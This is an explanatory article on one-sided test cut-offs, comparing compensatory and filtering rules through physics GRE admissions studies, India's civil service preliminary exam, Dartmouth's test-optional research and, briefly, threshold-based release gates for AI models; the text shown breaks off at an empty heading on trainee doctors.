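# One-sided test cut-offs in admissions and in AI safety evaluations

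## What does it mean for a test cut-off to work in only one direction?

A cut-off is the score that divides a pass from a failure. Graduate schools use cut-offs to narrow down applications, licensing boards use them to decide who may fly an aircraft, and companies that build advanced AI models use them to help decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. A cut-off works in only one direction when failing can end a candidate's chances but passing by a wide margin does not help.

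"One-sided" can describe how selectors use a score, how much they can learn from it, or how many people it affects. A test can be one-sided in one of these senses but not another, so arguments about such tests easily go wrong.

Specialists in educational testing call the dividing point a cut score. The glossary of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines it as a point on the scale at or above which scores are treated differently from scores below. This definition leaves open whether a score well above the point is worth more than one just above it. Two departments could both require at least 700 points, and one could then ignore the scores while the other ranked the remaining applicants by them.

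### Two rules, written as probabilities

Write $s$ for an applicant's test score, $c$ for the cut-off and $x$ for everything else in the file: grades, letters, research experience. A one-sided filter is a rule under which selectors reject everyone on the wrong side of the cut-off and ignore score differences among the rest. As a probability of admission:

- $P(\text{admit}) = 0$ if $s < c$
- $P(\text{admit}) = h(x)$ if $s \ge c$

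An applicant's chance of admission jumps from zero to $h(x)$ at the cut-off, and it stays the same for all higher scores because $h(x)$ does not depend on the score $s$. The size of the jump depends on the rest of the file, so applicants with the strongest files lose the most from a score below the cut-off, while applicants the committee would have rejected anyway lose nothing.

Under a compensatory rule, selectors add up several measures, so that strength on one can make up for weakness on another:

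- $P(\text{admit}) = F(w_1 s + w_2 x)$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive weights, $x$ is a single number such as grades, and $F$ is a function that rises with the total. Every extra point on the test helps a little, wherever on the scale it falls. Such a rule can have a cut-off on the total, but it has none on any single test. *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a tutorial for personnel-selection software, describes a version in which an employer ranks applicants from the top down on a composite score and sets a cut-off on that score.

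In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, published by the testing company ETS, Zieky and Perie describe a mathematics test with cut-offs of 30 in algebra and 26 in geometry. A student scores 36 in algebra and 20 in geometry. If students must pass each part separately, which Zieky and Perie call conjunctive scoring, this student fails on geometry. If points above the cut-off in one part can offset a shortfall in the other, the student passes, because the six spare points in algebra cover the six missing in geometry.

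Plenty of selectors combine a cut-off with a ranking. Brown's textbook chapter *Selection Decisions* describes employers who set a minimum on each measure and then rank the remaining applicants by a weighted sum. The probability of selection is zero below $c$ and $F(w_1 s + w_2 x)$ above it. This rule is not a one-sided filter, despite its hard cut-off, because extra points still improve an applicant's chances above the minimum. So the fact that a department rejects everyone below 700 does not show that its use of the test is one-sided. To show that, one has to compare applicants who scored 700 with applicants who scored 900.

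(The zero is an idealisation. A committee that treats 700 as a rule of thumb will let a few people through from below, and the honest description is then a small probability rather than none. The flat part above the line matters more for the definition.)

### Three applicants and a cut-off of 700

The physics GRE, a subject test for applicants to physics graduate programmes in the United States, is scored from 200 to 990. *The Physics GRE does not help applicants "stand out"* (Young and Caballero, 2020) gives 700 as a common cut-off. Suppose applicant A has a grade average of 3.9 out of 4.0 and a test score of 690, B has a 3.3 and a perfect 990, and C has a 3.3 and a 700.

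The figures in this example are invented, and only their pattern matters. Suppose that a department using the one-sided filter admits, among people who clear the cut-off, 60% of those with grades of 3.9 and 30% of those with 3.3. A second department uses a compensatory rule, which multiplies the grade by 200 and adds the test score. This gives A a total of 1,470, B 1,650 and C 1,360. The department then admits people with probability $1/(1+e^{-(T-1500)/100})$, where $T$ is the total. This probability follows an S-shaped curve and equals one half at 1,500.

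| Applicant | Grades | Score | Chance under the one-sided filter | Chance under the compensatory rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 690 | 0% | 43% |
| B | 3.3 | 990 | 30% | 82% |
| C | 3.3 | 700 | 30% | 20% |

The filter most obviously hurts A. Ten more points would raise A's chance from zero to 60%, whereas in the compensatory department they would raise it only from 43% to 45%. The filter also hurts B, though less visibly because B passes. The 290 points by which B beats the cut-off don't improve B's chance, which is the same as C's. C benefits because A is excluded and B's lead no longer counts.

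Only the order of A and B depends much on the invented weights. B comes out ahead of C under any compensatory rule that gives the score some weight, because their grades are equal. A comes out ahead of C as long as a full grade point is worth more than about 17 test points, which is a very low threshold. Whether A or B leads is a matter of taste, with B ahead only if the department values a grade point at less than 500 test points. A compensatory rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a brilliant score will make up for weak grades. A department that cares mostly about grades can consistently take A over B, but it cannot treat B and C alike.

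### Asymmetries in the decision, the evidence and the numbers

The asymmetry in the example so far is in how scores affect the decision. The ten points between A and C decide A's case entirely, while the 290 points between B and C have no effect. This is a fact about the selectors, and one can establish it by reading their rules or, if the rules aren't written down, by comparing admission rates at different scores among otherwise similar people.

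An asymmetry in the evidence, by contrast, concerns how far a pass or a failure should change anyone's belief about the candidate. Zieky and Perie note that most tests cannot distinguish well between people whose scores are very close, so students near the cut-off may pass or fail through random fluctuation. A's 690 and C's 700 are thus nearly the same evidence about how much physics each of them knows, yet the filter fails A and passes C. It also passes B, whose 990 may be quite different evidence from C's 700. The rule creates the jump at the cut-off, where there is no corresponding jump in knowledge of physics.

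One result of a test can still be more informative than the other. For example, an easy test might be passed by 95 out of 100 competent people and 60 out of 100 incompetent ones. If half the people who take it are competent, 61% of those who pass will be competent, barely above the original 50%, compared with only 11% of those who fail. A failure on this test is therefore much more informative than a pass. Statisticians measure this with likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a result is in the two groups. On a very hard test, a pass can be the more informative result, because few incompetent people pass and many competent ones fail. Selectors could use either test as a one-sided filter, so an outsider who knows only that the filter is one-sided can't tell which kind of test it uses.

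The number of candidates a test could penalise may also differ from the number it could benefit. The example has one A and one B, but real pools are rarely so even. In the applications that Young and Caballero studied, 16% of applicants had high grades and a low physics GRE score, while about 2% had low grades and a very high score. This gap depends on who applies and where one draws the lines for "high" and "low", not on how the committee decides. Even a department that added up grades and scores even-handedly would face the same percentages. They show how many applicants could be penalised, but not whether any committee penalises them or whether a low score deserves a penalty.

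### A one-sided paper in India's civil service examination

Graduate admissions committees do not publish their rule, so researchers usually have to infer it from the data. India's civil service examination, by contrast, has a written rule. The Union Public Service Commission (UPSC) uses the examination to choose recruits for the Indian Administrative Service, the foreign service, the police and some twenty other services. The first stage, the preliminary examination, has two multiple-choice papers of 200 marks each. Paper I covers current events, history, geography, government, economics and science. Paper II covers comprehension, reasoning and basic numeracy.

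In its February notice for the 2026 examination, UPSC (2026) set the minimum for Paper II at 33%, or 66 marks, and made the paper "qualifying" only. The Commission rejects any candidate who scores below 66 on Paper II, however high their Paper I mark. It chooses among the rest on Paper I marks alone, so a score of 190 on Paper II gives a candidate no advantage over a score of 66.

The cut-off on Paper I, by contrast, changes from year to year. The Commission aims to send about twelve or thirteen times as many people to the main examination as there are vacancies. UPSC's *Civil Services Examination, 2025* (2026) gives that year's cut-off as 92.66 for the general category, with lower cut-offs for the categories that have reserved places. These are the latest figures available, since ThePrint reported that the Commission will publish the 2026 cut-offs only after the final result. In 2025, a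 general-category candidate who scored 92 on Paper I and 190 on Paper II did not qualify for the main examination, but one who scored 92.66 and 66 did.

Whether Paper I is itself one-sided depends on the decision. A higher mark improves a candidate's chance of reaching the main examination. But preliminary marks do not count towards the final ranking, so a candidate who scored 150 starts the main examination level with one who barely qualified.

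The main examination uses both kinds of rule. Two language papers work like Paper II, with a minimum of 25% and no effect on rank. UPSC adds up the marks from the other seven papers and the interview, which carry 2,025 marks in total, so a strong essay can make up for a weak interview. But in 2025 it also required at least 10% in each of the seven papers, which makes that stage an example of the mixed rule Brown describes.

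A 190 on Paper II is presumably decent evidence of reasoning ability, but the Commission has chosen not to use it.

### Tests that decide the release of AI models

AI developers test their models before release and use some of the results to make decisions, much as schools use entrance examinations. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A safety evaluation tests how a model or its safeguards behave, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. A deployment gate is a rule that makes a model's release, or the safeguards it is released with, depend on the results.

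A low score is good in a capability evaluation, while a high score is good in a safety evaluation. Here, "pass" means a result on the permitted side of the threshold, whether that side is high or low, and "failure" means a result on the other side. If a developer sets its threshold at half of a set of hacking tasks, a model that solves 10% of them passes and a model that solves 55% fails. If the developer requires a model to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests, a model that refuses 99% passes and one that refuses 90% fails. These terms are slightly awkward for capability evaluations, because a model that fails most of the hacking tasks passes the evaluation.

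The earlier definitions also apply to deployment gates. A gate is a one-sided filter if the developer treats a model that solves 10% of the hacking tasks the same as one that solves 45%, while a model that solves 55% faces a delay, a refusal or heavier safeguards. A gate can also be compensatory, if the developer lets strong safeguards make up for a dangerous capability. Which kind a developer runs depends on its rules and conduct, while how much anyone learns from a pass depends on the test.

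In NCME's usage, a false positive is a candidate who passes the test but doesn't truly meet the standard. At a deployment gate, that is a dangerous model that passes. People who think of a capability evaluation as an alarm will call the same model a false negative, because the alarm didn't go off. Zieky and Perie observe that in most academic settings it is hard to tell which kind of error does more harm, but that licensing airline pilots is an easy case, because passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly worse than failing someone who deserves to pass. A gate meant to keep a dangerous model from the public is more like pilot licensing than admission to a physics department.

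## Did high physics GRE scores help applicants get into graduate school?

According to MSUToday (2021), Michigan State University's news site, ETS, the company that runs the physics GRE, says on the exam's website that doing well helps a student stand out among the thousands of files that committees review. If that is true, the exam is not a one-sided filter, because points above the minimum also help. They should most help applicants whom a committee would otherwise overlook.

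Young and Caballero checked this promise against committees' actual decisions and concluded that it was wrong. A high score did not seem to help the applicants who most needed help, while a low score seemed to hurt applicants who were otherwise competitive. The evidence that low scores hurt applicants is fairly good, but the evidence that committees ignored high scores is much weaker. Some of the study's results are what we would expect if departments simply added grades and scores together.

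### The applications

The records come from four public universities in the Big Ten (a group of large, mostly Midwestern universities) and one private Midwestern university, according to *Investigating institutional influence on graduate program admissions* (Mikkelsen, Young and Caballero, 2020). They cover 2017 and 2018 and include 5,738 applications, 5,314 of them with a physics GRE score. About half of those came from domestic students. Mikkelsen and colleagues excluded the international applications because so many had perfect scores and because comparable information about universities outside the United States is hard to get. Young and Caballero also used only domestic applications, 2,537 in all.

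They grouped the applications by grades and by score. Among applicants with grades below 3.5, committees admitted about the same proportion of those who scored between 700 and 870 as of those who scored between 880 and 990. Applicants with better grades had worse chances if their score was low.

They then counted the applicants in each position. About 400 applications (16%) had high grades but a score below 700, so the exam could hurt these applicants. About 50 (2%) had grades below 3.5 but a score of at least 880, so the exam could help them. On this count, the exam could hurt far more people than it could help.

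Young and Caballero found a similar pattern when they looked at where applicants had studied. A high score did not seem to raise the chances of applicants from small universities or from less selective ones. Applicants from small colleges are the ones a high score would most plausibly help, because a committee that has never heard of a college can't tell what its top grades are worth, and a national exam lets it compare applicants on the same test.

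### Mediation and moderation

Young and Caballero backed up these comparisons with two kinds of statistical model. One was a mediation analysis, which researchers use to test whether one factor works through another. Good grades might help an applicant directly, because committees like them, or indirectly, because good students also tend to do well on the physics GRE and committees like high scores. The usual method is to estimate the effect of grades on admission, add the exam score to the model, and see how much the effect shrinks. It shrank substantially, and they concluded that a large part of the effect of grades came through the exam score.

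A moderation analysis asks whether the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. With $G$ for grades, $S$ for the exam score and $p$ for the probability of admission, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 G + b_2 S + b_3 (G \times S)$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of admission, where the odds are the chance of getting in divided by the chance of not getting in. The last term is the interaction between grades and exam score. If $b_3$ is zero, extra points on the exam multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. If it is negative, that factor is larger for applicants with weak grades than for those with strong ones, and if it is positive, the factor is smaller. Young and Caballero estimated $b_3$ at 0.024, with a confidence interval from -0.114 to 0.154, so they found no sign that grades changed the effect of the score.

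The version published in *Physical Review Physics Education Research* in 2021 uses the same 2,537 applications as the 2020 preprint and reaches the same conclusion. Its abstract is a little more specific about the penalty, saying that it applies to applicants with middling to high grades. The paper presents the mediation results as a structural equation model, which is a set of linked regressions based on the researcher's assumptions about which variables affect which.

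The physicist Michael Weissman sharply criticized those arrows. Grades and exam scores are correlated, and correlation is the same in both directions. Weissman (2021), in *Invalid Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research*, therefore points out that the method would report mediation for any two correlated causes, whether or not one acts through the other. It seems more natural to suppose that grades and scores both reflect something else, such as how hard a student has worked at physics. Weissman published a version of the criticism the next year as *Invalid Methods and False Answers*. His objection to the mediation claim is sound, but it doesn't settle whether high scores helped applicants get in. Even a correct mediation analysis would only show how much grades and scores overlap, not whether a 950 helps an applicant more than a 750.

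### Gender and race

Weissman (2023) notes in *Comment on "Rubric-based holistic review represents a change"* that, in the published models, women and applicants from under-represented minorities had better chances of admission than other applicants with the same grades and physics GRE scores. So the committees were weighing something besides grades and scores, but we can't tell from the data whether it was gender and race themselves or other things in the applicants' files that correlate with them.

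It is tempting to infer that dropping the exam would help both groups. For women, the coefficients do point that way. For minority applicants they point the other way, because in this pool the gap in grades was wider than the gap in scores. The model's coefficient between minority status and grades is -0.48. The one between minority status and the exam score is -0.31 in total, made up of a direct part of -0.094 and a part that runs through grades. A committee that moved weight from the exam to grades could therefore have ended up admitting fewer minority applicants, and Weissman complains that the paper doesn't mention this. (That holds only if the weight goes to grades. A committee could also move it to letters or research.)

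### A compensatory rule would produce much of this

In Young and Caballero's data, grades and scores had similar effects on admission, applicants with high scores and low grades did about as well as those with low scores and high grades, and admission rates were highest for applicants with near-perfect scores. All three patterns would appear if none of the five departments had a cut-off and all of them added grades and scores together, giving each about the same weight.

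A strict filter at 700 fits the comparison of the two mismatched groups badly. It would reject every applicant with high grades and a low score, while leaving those with low grades and a high score whatever chance their grades gave them. The two groups could do equally well only if applicants with low grades and a high score also had almost no chance.

The interaction term fits a compensatory rule too. The invented compensatory department in the previous section has an interaction of exactly zero, because its log odds are a sum with no product term. In that department, raising the score from 700 to 990 still increased the chance of admission from 20% to 82% for an applicant with a 3.3 average. A zero interaction means that a higher score multiplies the odds of admission by the same factor for applicants with weak grades as for everyone else, so if high scores help anyone, they help those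 applicants too.

"Stand out" could mean two things here. If ETS meant that a high score helps overlooked applicants more than others, an interaction near zero is evidence against its promise. If ETS meant only that a high score improves overlooked applicants' chances, the interaction isn't evidence for or against the promise.

(Nor does it rule out a filter. Suppose a department admits 2% of people below its cut-off whatever their grades, and above it 60% of those with strong grades and 30% of those with weak ones. Crossing the line then multiplies the odds by more than 70 for strong applicants and by 21 for weak ones, which is a positive interaction. But if the department makes more exceptions for people with strong grades, as real committees presumably do, the two factors move closer together and the interaction shrinks.)

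### Sixteen per cent against two

The claim that the exam hurts more people than it helps leans heavily on the sizes of the two groups, and these depend on where one draws the lines. Take a simpler case with one dividing line for grades and one for scores. Let $H$ be the share of applicants with high grades and $T$ the share with high scores. Some people belong to both, and removing them from each share leaves

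$$\text{(high grades, low score)} - \text{(low grades, high score)} = H - T$$

If both lines run through the median, $H$ and $T$ are each one half and the difference is zero. The two mismatched groups are therefore the same size, regardless of what the exam measures or how committees use it.

The cut-off for a "high" score is much further from the median than the cut-off for a "low" score. Among all test-takers in the country, according to Mikkelsen and colleagues, a score of 620 was at the 32nd percentile and a score of 800 at the 67th. A "low" score of less than 700 therefore covers roughly the bottom half, while a "high" score of 880 or more covers only part of the top third. Applicants with low grades and a score of 750 or 850 are in neither group, though under a compensatory rule their scores help them too.

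Cut-offs of 700 and 880 are the right ones if committees really penalise scores below 700 and take notice only from 880 up. Whether they do is in dispute, and a count based on those cut-offs can't settle it. Weissman similarly complains that the comparison depends on arbitrary definitions of high and low.

Weissman's other objection is that funding, supervisors and jobs limit the number of graduate students, so a change in admissions criteria changes who gets in but hardly affects how many. When a committee turns down someone with a 3.9 GPA and a GRE score of 650, another applicant takes the place. That person may have a 3.6 and a 760, and would not be counted among the 2% who could "benefit". Sixteen per cent can therefore be exposed to a penalty without the pool as a whole losing anything.

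### How flat is the stretch above 700?

In the direct comparison, applicants with low grades were admitted at about the same rate whether they scored 700 to 870 or 880 to 990. This is the study's best evidence for a one-sided filter, because it is the result we would expect from one. But the higher-scoring group contains only about 50 applications. If the true admission rate in a group that size were 30%, the number of offers would range by chance from 9 to 21 in most samples, or from 18% to 42%. High scores could therefore have given these applicants a real advantage of ten percentage points or so, even though the observed rates were about equal.

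The effective number may be smaller still, because one student may have applied to several of the five departments. The records are anonymous, but Mikkelsen and colleagues looked for applications with matching details and found that up to 18.8% of their data could be duplicates.

Applicants also choose where to apply, which could make high scores look less helpful than they were. A student with a 3.3 average and a 720 who applies to a large research department probably has another reason for optimism, such as a good summer in a laboratory. A student with a 3.3 and a 960 may be relying on the score. If so, the lower scorers have stronger applications in other respects, and similar admission rates would hide the advantage of a high score. Checking this would require the applicants' letters and research records.

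Pooling data from several departments can also make strict cut-offs look like a gradual preference for higher scores. Suppose five departments have cut-offs at 600, 650, 700, 750 and 800, and each admits 30% of the applicants who meet its cut-off, however far above it they score. An applicant's average chance of admission across the five is then 6% at 600, 12% at 650, 18% at 700, 24% at 750 and 30% at 800 or above.

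### Why a straight line can't find a threshold

The regression models don't solve these problems, because each has a single linear term for the score. In such a model, ten extra points multiply the odds by the same factor at 650 as at 950. The model will fit a positive slope to any data in which high scorers do better than low scorers, including data produced by a one-sided cut-off.

In an invented example, a department admits 5% of applicants who score around 650 and 30% of those who score above its cut-off of 700. Equal numbers of applicants have each of four scores. The last column shows the logistic curve that best fits these rates.

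| Score | Actual admission rate | Rate according to the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | 5% | 13% |
| 750 | 30% | 19% |
| 850 | 30% | 27% |
| 950 | 30% | 36% |

The model has the chance of admission almost doubling between 750 and 950, where in fact nothing happens.

*Metrics First, Diversity Later* (Posselt, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019), the other main study of physics admissions from the same period, used 2,904 applications to six large and selective physics programmes. More than half of the applications were international. The study looked separately at who made the shortlist and who on the shortlist got an offer, two decisions that Young and Caballero's analysis combines. Earlier interviews had suggested that professors use scores to narrow the pool and then read the remaining files more broadly. One professor said that applicants first had "to be above a bar". Posselt and colleagues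 therefore expected the scores to stop mattering once the shortlist was drawn up.

In the five programmes that used the physics GRE, higher scores improved applicants' odds of reaching the shortlist and, once shortlisted, of getting an offer. With grades and other scores held equal, each extra point multiplied the odds by 1.006 at the first stage and 1.005 at the second. A 100-point difference raised the odds by about 80% and 65% respectively.

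A pure filter could have produced the shortlist figure, even though these results look like strong evidence against one. The one-sided department in the table has a fitted odds ratio of 1.0043 per point, not far short of what Posselt and colleagues found, and its whole slope comes from the penalty for low scores. The second figure is harder to explain this way, because the committees had already removed many of the low scorers by then. I would give it more weight than anything else in the regressions, though a few low scorers who reached the shortlist and then did badly could still account for part of it.

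Each study somewhat limits how the other can be interpreted. The middle of the 880 to 990 band is about 150 points above the middle of the 700 to 870 band. If the odds of admission rose by a factor of 1.006 per point throughout, an applicant with low grades and a 20% chance in the lower band would have about a 38% chance in the higher one. Fifty applications would probably be enough to reveal a gap that wide, but none appeared. So a steep, steady rise in the chance of admission with higher scores looks unlikely for applicants with weak grades. A smaller rise, or none, remains possible.

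### What would settle it

A better model would let the penalty and the reward differ. With $c$ for a department's cut-off and $x$ for the rest of the file:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = f(x) + \alpha \cdot [s \ge c] + \beta \cdot \max(s - c, 0)$$

The bracket equals one for applicants at or above the cut-off and zero for the rest, so $\alpha$ measures the jump at the cut-off and $\beta$ measures the value of each point above it. A full version would also allow a slope below the cut-off. A one-sided filter has a large $\alpha$ and a $\beta$ of zero. A compensatory rule has no jump and a positive $\beta$. A department that sets a minimum and then ranks the remaining applicants has a jump and a positive $\beta$.

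This requires knowing each department's cut-off, if it has one. If departments won't disclose it, an analyst can fit a separate flexible curve to each department's data and see whether it rises sharply at some point and then levels off. Fitting one curve to all five departments would bring back the pooling problem.

Where the cut-off is known, it also helps to compare applicants just above and below it. Physics GRE scores move in steps of ten points, and people with 690 and 700 know about the same amount of physics, so a large difference in their admission rates must come from the rule. But students who know about a minimum of 700 may not apply with 690, and those who do may be unusual. The comparison also measures only the effect of reaching the cut-off, not whether 990 is better than 700, which is the half of the question that Young and Caballero's data leave open.

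For that half, we mainly need more applicants with weak grades and excellent scores. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the admission rate from 25% to 35%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 330 applicants in each band. That is six or seven times as many as the higher band has here, so we would need records from many more departments or years.

An experiment could test whether high scores helped applicants without using admissions records. *Making graduate admissions in physics more equitable* (Young, Tollefson and Caballero, 2023) describes a study in which researchers rated the same application for a laboratory job more highly under a man's name than under a woman's. Researchers could similarly give physics professors files that were identical except for the score, with a 720 on some and a 960 on others, and ask whom they would admit. Because the scores would be assigned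 at random, neither the applicants' choices nor the unseen letters could distort the result. However, professors may behave differently when no real place is at stake.

### After the rubric

Michigan State's physics department, where Young and Caballero worked, changed its admissions procedure in 2018. *Rubric-based holistic review* (Young, Tollefson and colleagues, 2021) describes the new procedure. Faculty members rated every applicant as low, medium or high on 18 measures, covering grades, test scores, research experience, fit with the programme and traits such as perseverance. The department combined the ratings into a weighted average but set no cut-off on it. The files then went to professors in each research area, who picked the applicants they wanted.

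On paper, the rubric is a compensatory rule, with the physics GRE as one small item among many. By design, once a score earns a "high", further points add nothing to the total.

Young and colleagues report that before the change, a model using only the physics GRE, grades and the quantitative part of the general GRE could correctly predict the outcome for three out of four applicants. Afterwards, those scores and grades no longer determined who got in. Weissman gives scores of 0.76 for predictions under the old system and 0.63 under the new one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Even a model with access to the rubric ratings reached only 0.67, which suggests that the professors also relied on things outside the rubric.

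Low scores seem to have become less of a barrier under the rubric. Weissman read individual applicants' results off the published graphs and identified the lowest tenth among those admitted under the rubric, separately for grades, the quantitative GRE and the physics GRE. Only 3.9% of the results of people admitted under the old system were that low. The change was clear for grades and the quantitative GRE. The physics GRE changed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so even this before-and-after comparison is not firm evidence that the department had been screening people out on the physics exam.

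The department has since dropped GRE scores from the rubric. According to Young and colleagues, only about a quarter of physics and astronomy programmes in the United States and Canada still required or recommended the scores by mid-2023, and most of the others made them optional. The missing analysis is now harder to do with new data, because applicants who can choose whether to send a score will mostly send good ones.

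## Do other admissions tests reward high scores?

The physics records included too few applicants with weak grades and excellent scores to show whether a high score helped them. Two other kinds of selection provide better evidence. Dartmouth College, a very selective private college, holds test scores that some applicants asked it to ignore, so economists there could compare applicants who submitted high scores with those who withheld them. Directors of American hospital training programmes have said in surveys which exam scores lead them to reject doctors and which almost guarantee an interview. High scores help some applicants in both settings, but for different reasons.

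### Scores that Dartmouth agreed to ignore

Until the pandemic, Dartmouth required a score on the SAT or the ACT, the two main American college entrance tests. It then made scores optional. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, compared about 42,000 applications from 2017 and 2018, when scores were required, with about 57,000 from 2021 and 2022, when 46% of applicants withheld theirs. They converted ACT results to the SAT scale, which runs from 400 to 1600.

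Researchers normally can't see a withheld score. But many students have their results sent to colleges when they take the test, and only later decide that they don't want them considered. Dartmouth's admissions officers then leave the score out of the decision, but it stays in the college's records. Sacerdote and colleagues found these scores for about 5,000 of the 26,000 applicants who had withheld theirs.

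To make those 5,000 stand for all 26,000, they sorted scores into bands 50 points wide and gave each hidden score in band $b$ a weight:

$$w_b = \frac{P_b N - r_b}{k_b}$$

Here $P_b$ is the share of applicants who scored in the band when scores were compulsory, $N$ is the number of applicants in the optional years, $r_b$ is the number who reported a score in the band, and $k_b$ is the number of hidden scores in it. Suppose that 8% of applicants used to score between 1450 and 1490, and that 10,000 people now apply. We would expect 800 of them to score in that band. If 480 reported their scores, the other 320 must have withheld them. If Dartmouth holds scores for 64 of those 320, each of the 64 counts as five applicants.

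The weights are right only if scores were distributed the same way in both periods, which is questionable because the pool grew by 35% and an optional policy presumably attracts people with low scores. An error in the weights would affect only results that combine several bands. Every hidden score in a band gets the same weight, so the weight doesn't change the admission rate within that band.

Sacerdote and colleagues say their key assumption is that, within a band, the withholders whose scores Dartmouth has are typical of those whose scores it lacks. They made this assumption and calculated the weights separately for less advantaged applicants and for everyone else. Applicants counted as less advantaged if they were the first in their family to go to college, came from a high school in the most deprived fifth of American high schools, or lived in a neighbourhood with below-median income.

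### What showing a high score was worth

These are the admission rates that follow from the study's regression for the optional years, which splits scores at 1420:

| Applicants | Below 1420, withheld | Below 1420, reported | 1420 or above, withheld | 1420 or above, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less advantaged | 4.4% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 10.2% |
| More advantaged | 1.8% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 8.2% |

Less advantaged applicants with high scores were about 3.6 times as likely to get in if they reported them. Reporting a low score lowered less advantaged applicants' chance of admission by about 1.3 percentage points. So the reward was larger than the penalty, the reverse of the pattern Young and Caballero described in physics, although the penalty could not have exceeded 4.4 points because the admission rate started at 4.4%.

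Among more advantaged applicants who withheld their scores, high scorers were admitted more than twice as often as low scorers, even though admissions officers could not see the scores. The officers must have been responding to something else that accompanies high scores, such as good grades in hard courses. An admission rate that rises with scores is therefore weak evidence that selectors reward the scores themselves. The physics studies could not separate the effect of scores from the effect of these other strengths, because nearly every committee saw nearly every score. Among less advantaged applicants who withheld their scores at Dartmouth, high scorers did no better than low scorers, so any advantage that high scorers in this group get from submitting seems to come from the score itself.

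Sacerdote and colleagues write that more advantaged applicants gained nothing by reporting, which seems inconsistent with the 4.6% and 8.2% in the table. This is partly because the top group runs from 1420 to 1600, and people with a 1580 report far more often than people with a 1430. Narrower bands give a fairer comparison. Among applicants with scores between 1450 and 1490 whose parents had been to college, Dartmouth admitted 3.6% of reporters and 2.6% of withholders. Among less advantaged applicants in that band, the rates were 7.4% and 2.0%, so pooling does not explain the large benefit they got from reporting.

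For less advantaged applicants, the benefit of reporting a score also kept growing, from about five percentage points in that band to ten at 1550. Points well above the usual minimum still improved an applicant's chances, which the physics data did not show.

Applicants chose whether to report their scores, so the comparison is not an experiment. Good advice from a school counsellor might lead a student both to report a 1480 and to write a better essay, which would exaggerate the benefit of reporting. There is also a bias in the other direction. McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023), in *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, found that applicants are more likely to report a score that is high for someone with their grades, so among people with the same score, reporters tend to have weaker grades. When Sacerdote and colleagues allowed for recruited athletes and early applications, their estimate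 of the extra benefit from reporting a high score rather than a low one rose from 8.7 to 9.8 points for the less advantaged group.

### Why a 1400 counts for more from a weaker school

When all applicants had to submit a score, Dartmouth admitted 8.0% of less advantaged applicants who scored between 1400 and 1440, and 3.8% of other applicants in that range. Its admissions officers read a score against the applicant's school and neighbourhood. Sacerdote and colleagues give the example of a small rural school where three quarters of students score below 1200. A 1400 is exceptional there but may be ordinary at a wealthy suburban school.

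One of two possible explanations for why showing the score helps some applicants more than others is that it gives the officer more new information about them. An officer who doesn't know the rural school, like a physics committee reading top grades from an obscure college, has little to go on and might guess that the applicant would score about 1150. A 1400 changes that guess a great deal, whereas at the suburban school it only confirms what the officer assumed. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the regressions, the bonus for reporting a high score was 5.0 points for applicants from schools that sent Dartmouth ten or fewer applications and 4.2 points for those from schools that sent more, a difference well within the margin of error.

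At the same visible score, Dartmouth admitted less advantaged applicants at about twice the rate of more advantaged ones. The information a score gives about future grades can't explain this gap. Among students who enrolled with a 1500, the less advantaged averaged about a tenth of a grade point lower in their first year, so choosing only for grades would have given them about equal or slightly worse chances. Part of the reward for a high score evidently came from Dartmouth's choice to give credit for what it took to get the score, and perhaps to widen its intake.

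Applicants did not know this. Dartmouth's public figures showed that half its students had scored at least 1520 and three quarters at least 1440. About half of applicants with scores of 1400 to 1440 withheld them, whatever their background, in effect applying a cut-off to themselves that the college wasn't using.

(A cut-off that moves with the applicant's background could imitate a steady reward, since more people would clear their own bar as scores rose. According to Ruiz (2024), in *Dartmouth’s Decision to Reinstate the Standardized Testing Requirement is Flawed*, the admissions office does not intend to use strict cut-offs.)

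### Objections, and evidence from other colleges

Dartmouth used an earlier version of this research to justify requiring scores again in 2024. Ruiz, who led the college's Latino alumni association, objected that expensive tutoring inflates scores and that the SAT measures a narrow skill. In The Dartmouth's *Reinstate the Test-Optional Policy* (2024), student writers argued that if disadvantaged students were wrongly withholding good scores, the college could tell them to submit those scores. This is a strong objection to the policy, but it assumes that the scores would have helped the applicants.

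FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, similarly complained that Dartmouth advertised its high average scores and then faulted poor applicants for taking them at face value. NTPA's *Response to FairTest’s Critique of the Recent Sacerdote et al. Research* (2025), a reply from a trade body for test-preparation companies, quotes this complaint and concedes the point. FairTest also asked how many disadvantaged students had withheld a score above 1400, which the study doesn't report, and how many never apply to colleges that require scores. The study's totals give limited evidence on the second question. When scores became optional, less advantaged applicants fell from 24% to 20% of the pool, but their number rose from roughly 10,100 to 11,400 because the pool grew.

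The most damaging objection is that all the data come from one college. EconoFact's fact check *Did Dartmouth researchers find that a test optional policy reduced its admission* (2024) also warns that the results may not hold elsewhere. NTPA responds by citing research on other elite colleges. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) did find that scores predict college grades far better than school grades do across a wider group of such colleges. But a test can predict grades well at a college that gives no credit for high scores, so this finding doesn't answer the objection.

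McManus and his co-authors, Howell and Hurwitz, come closer to an answer. They studied applications to 50 selective American colleges for entry in 2021, using College Board records that include scores the applicants withheld. Howell and Hurwitz work for the College Board, which owns the SAT. Among the top quarter of each college's applicants by score, those who reported their scores had an admission rate at least three percentage points higher at 58% of the colleges, and those who withheld them did better at 18%. In the bottom quarter, those who withheld their scores did better at 56% of the colleges and those who reported them did better at 14%. These are raw rates, not adjusted for grades. Still, most of the colleges seem to have rewarded high scores as well as penalising low ones, while a sizeable minority show no sign of a reward.

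### Two thresholds for trainee doctors

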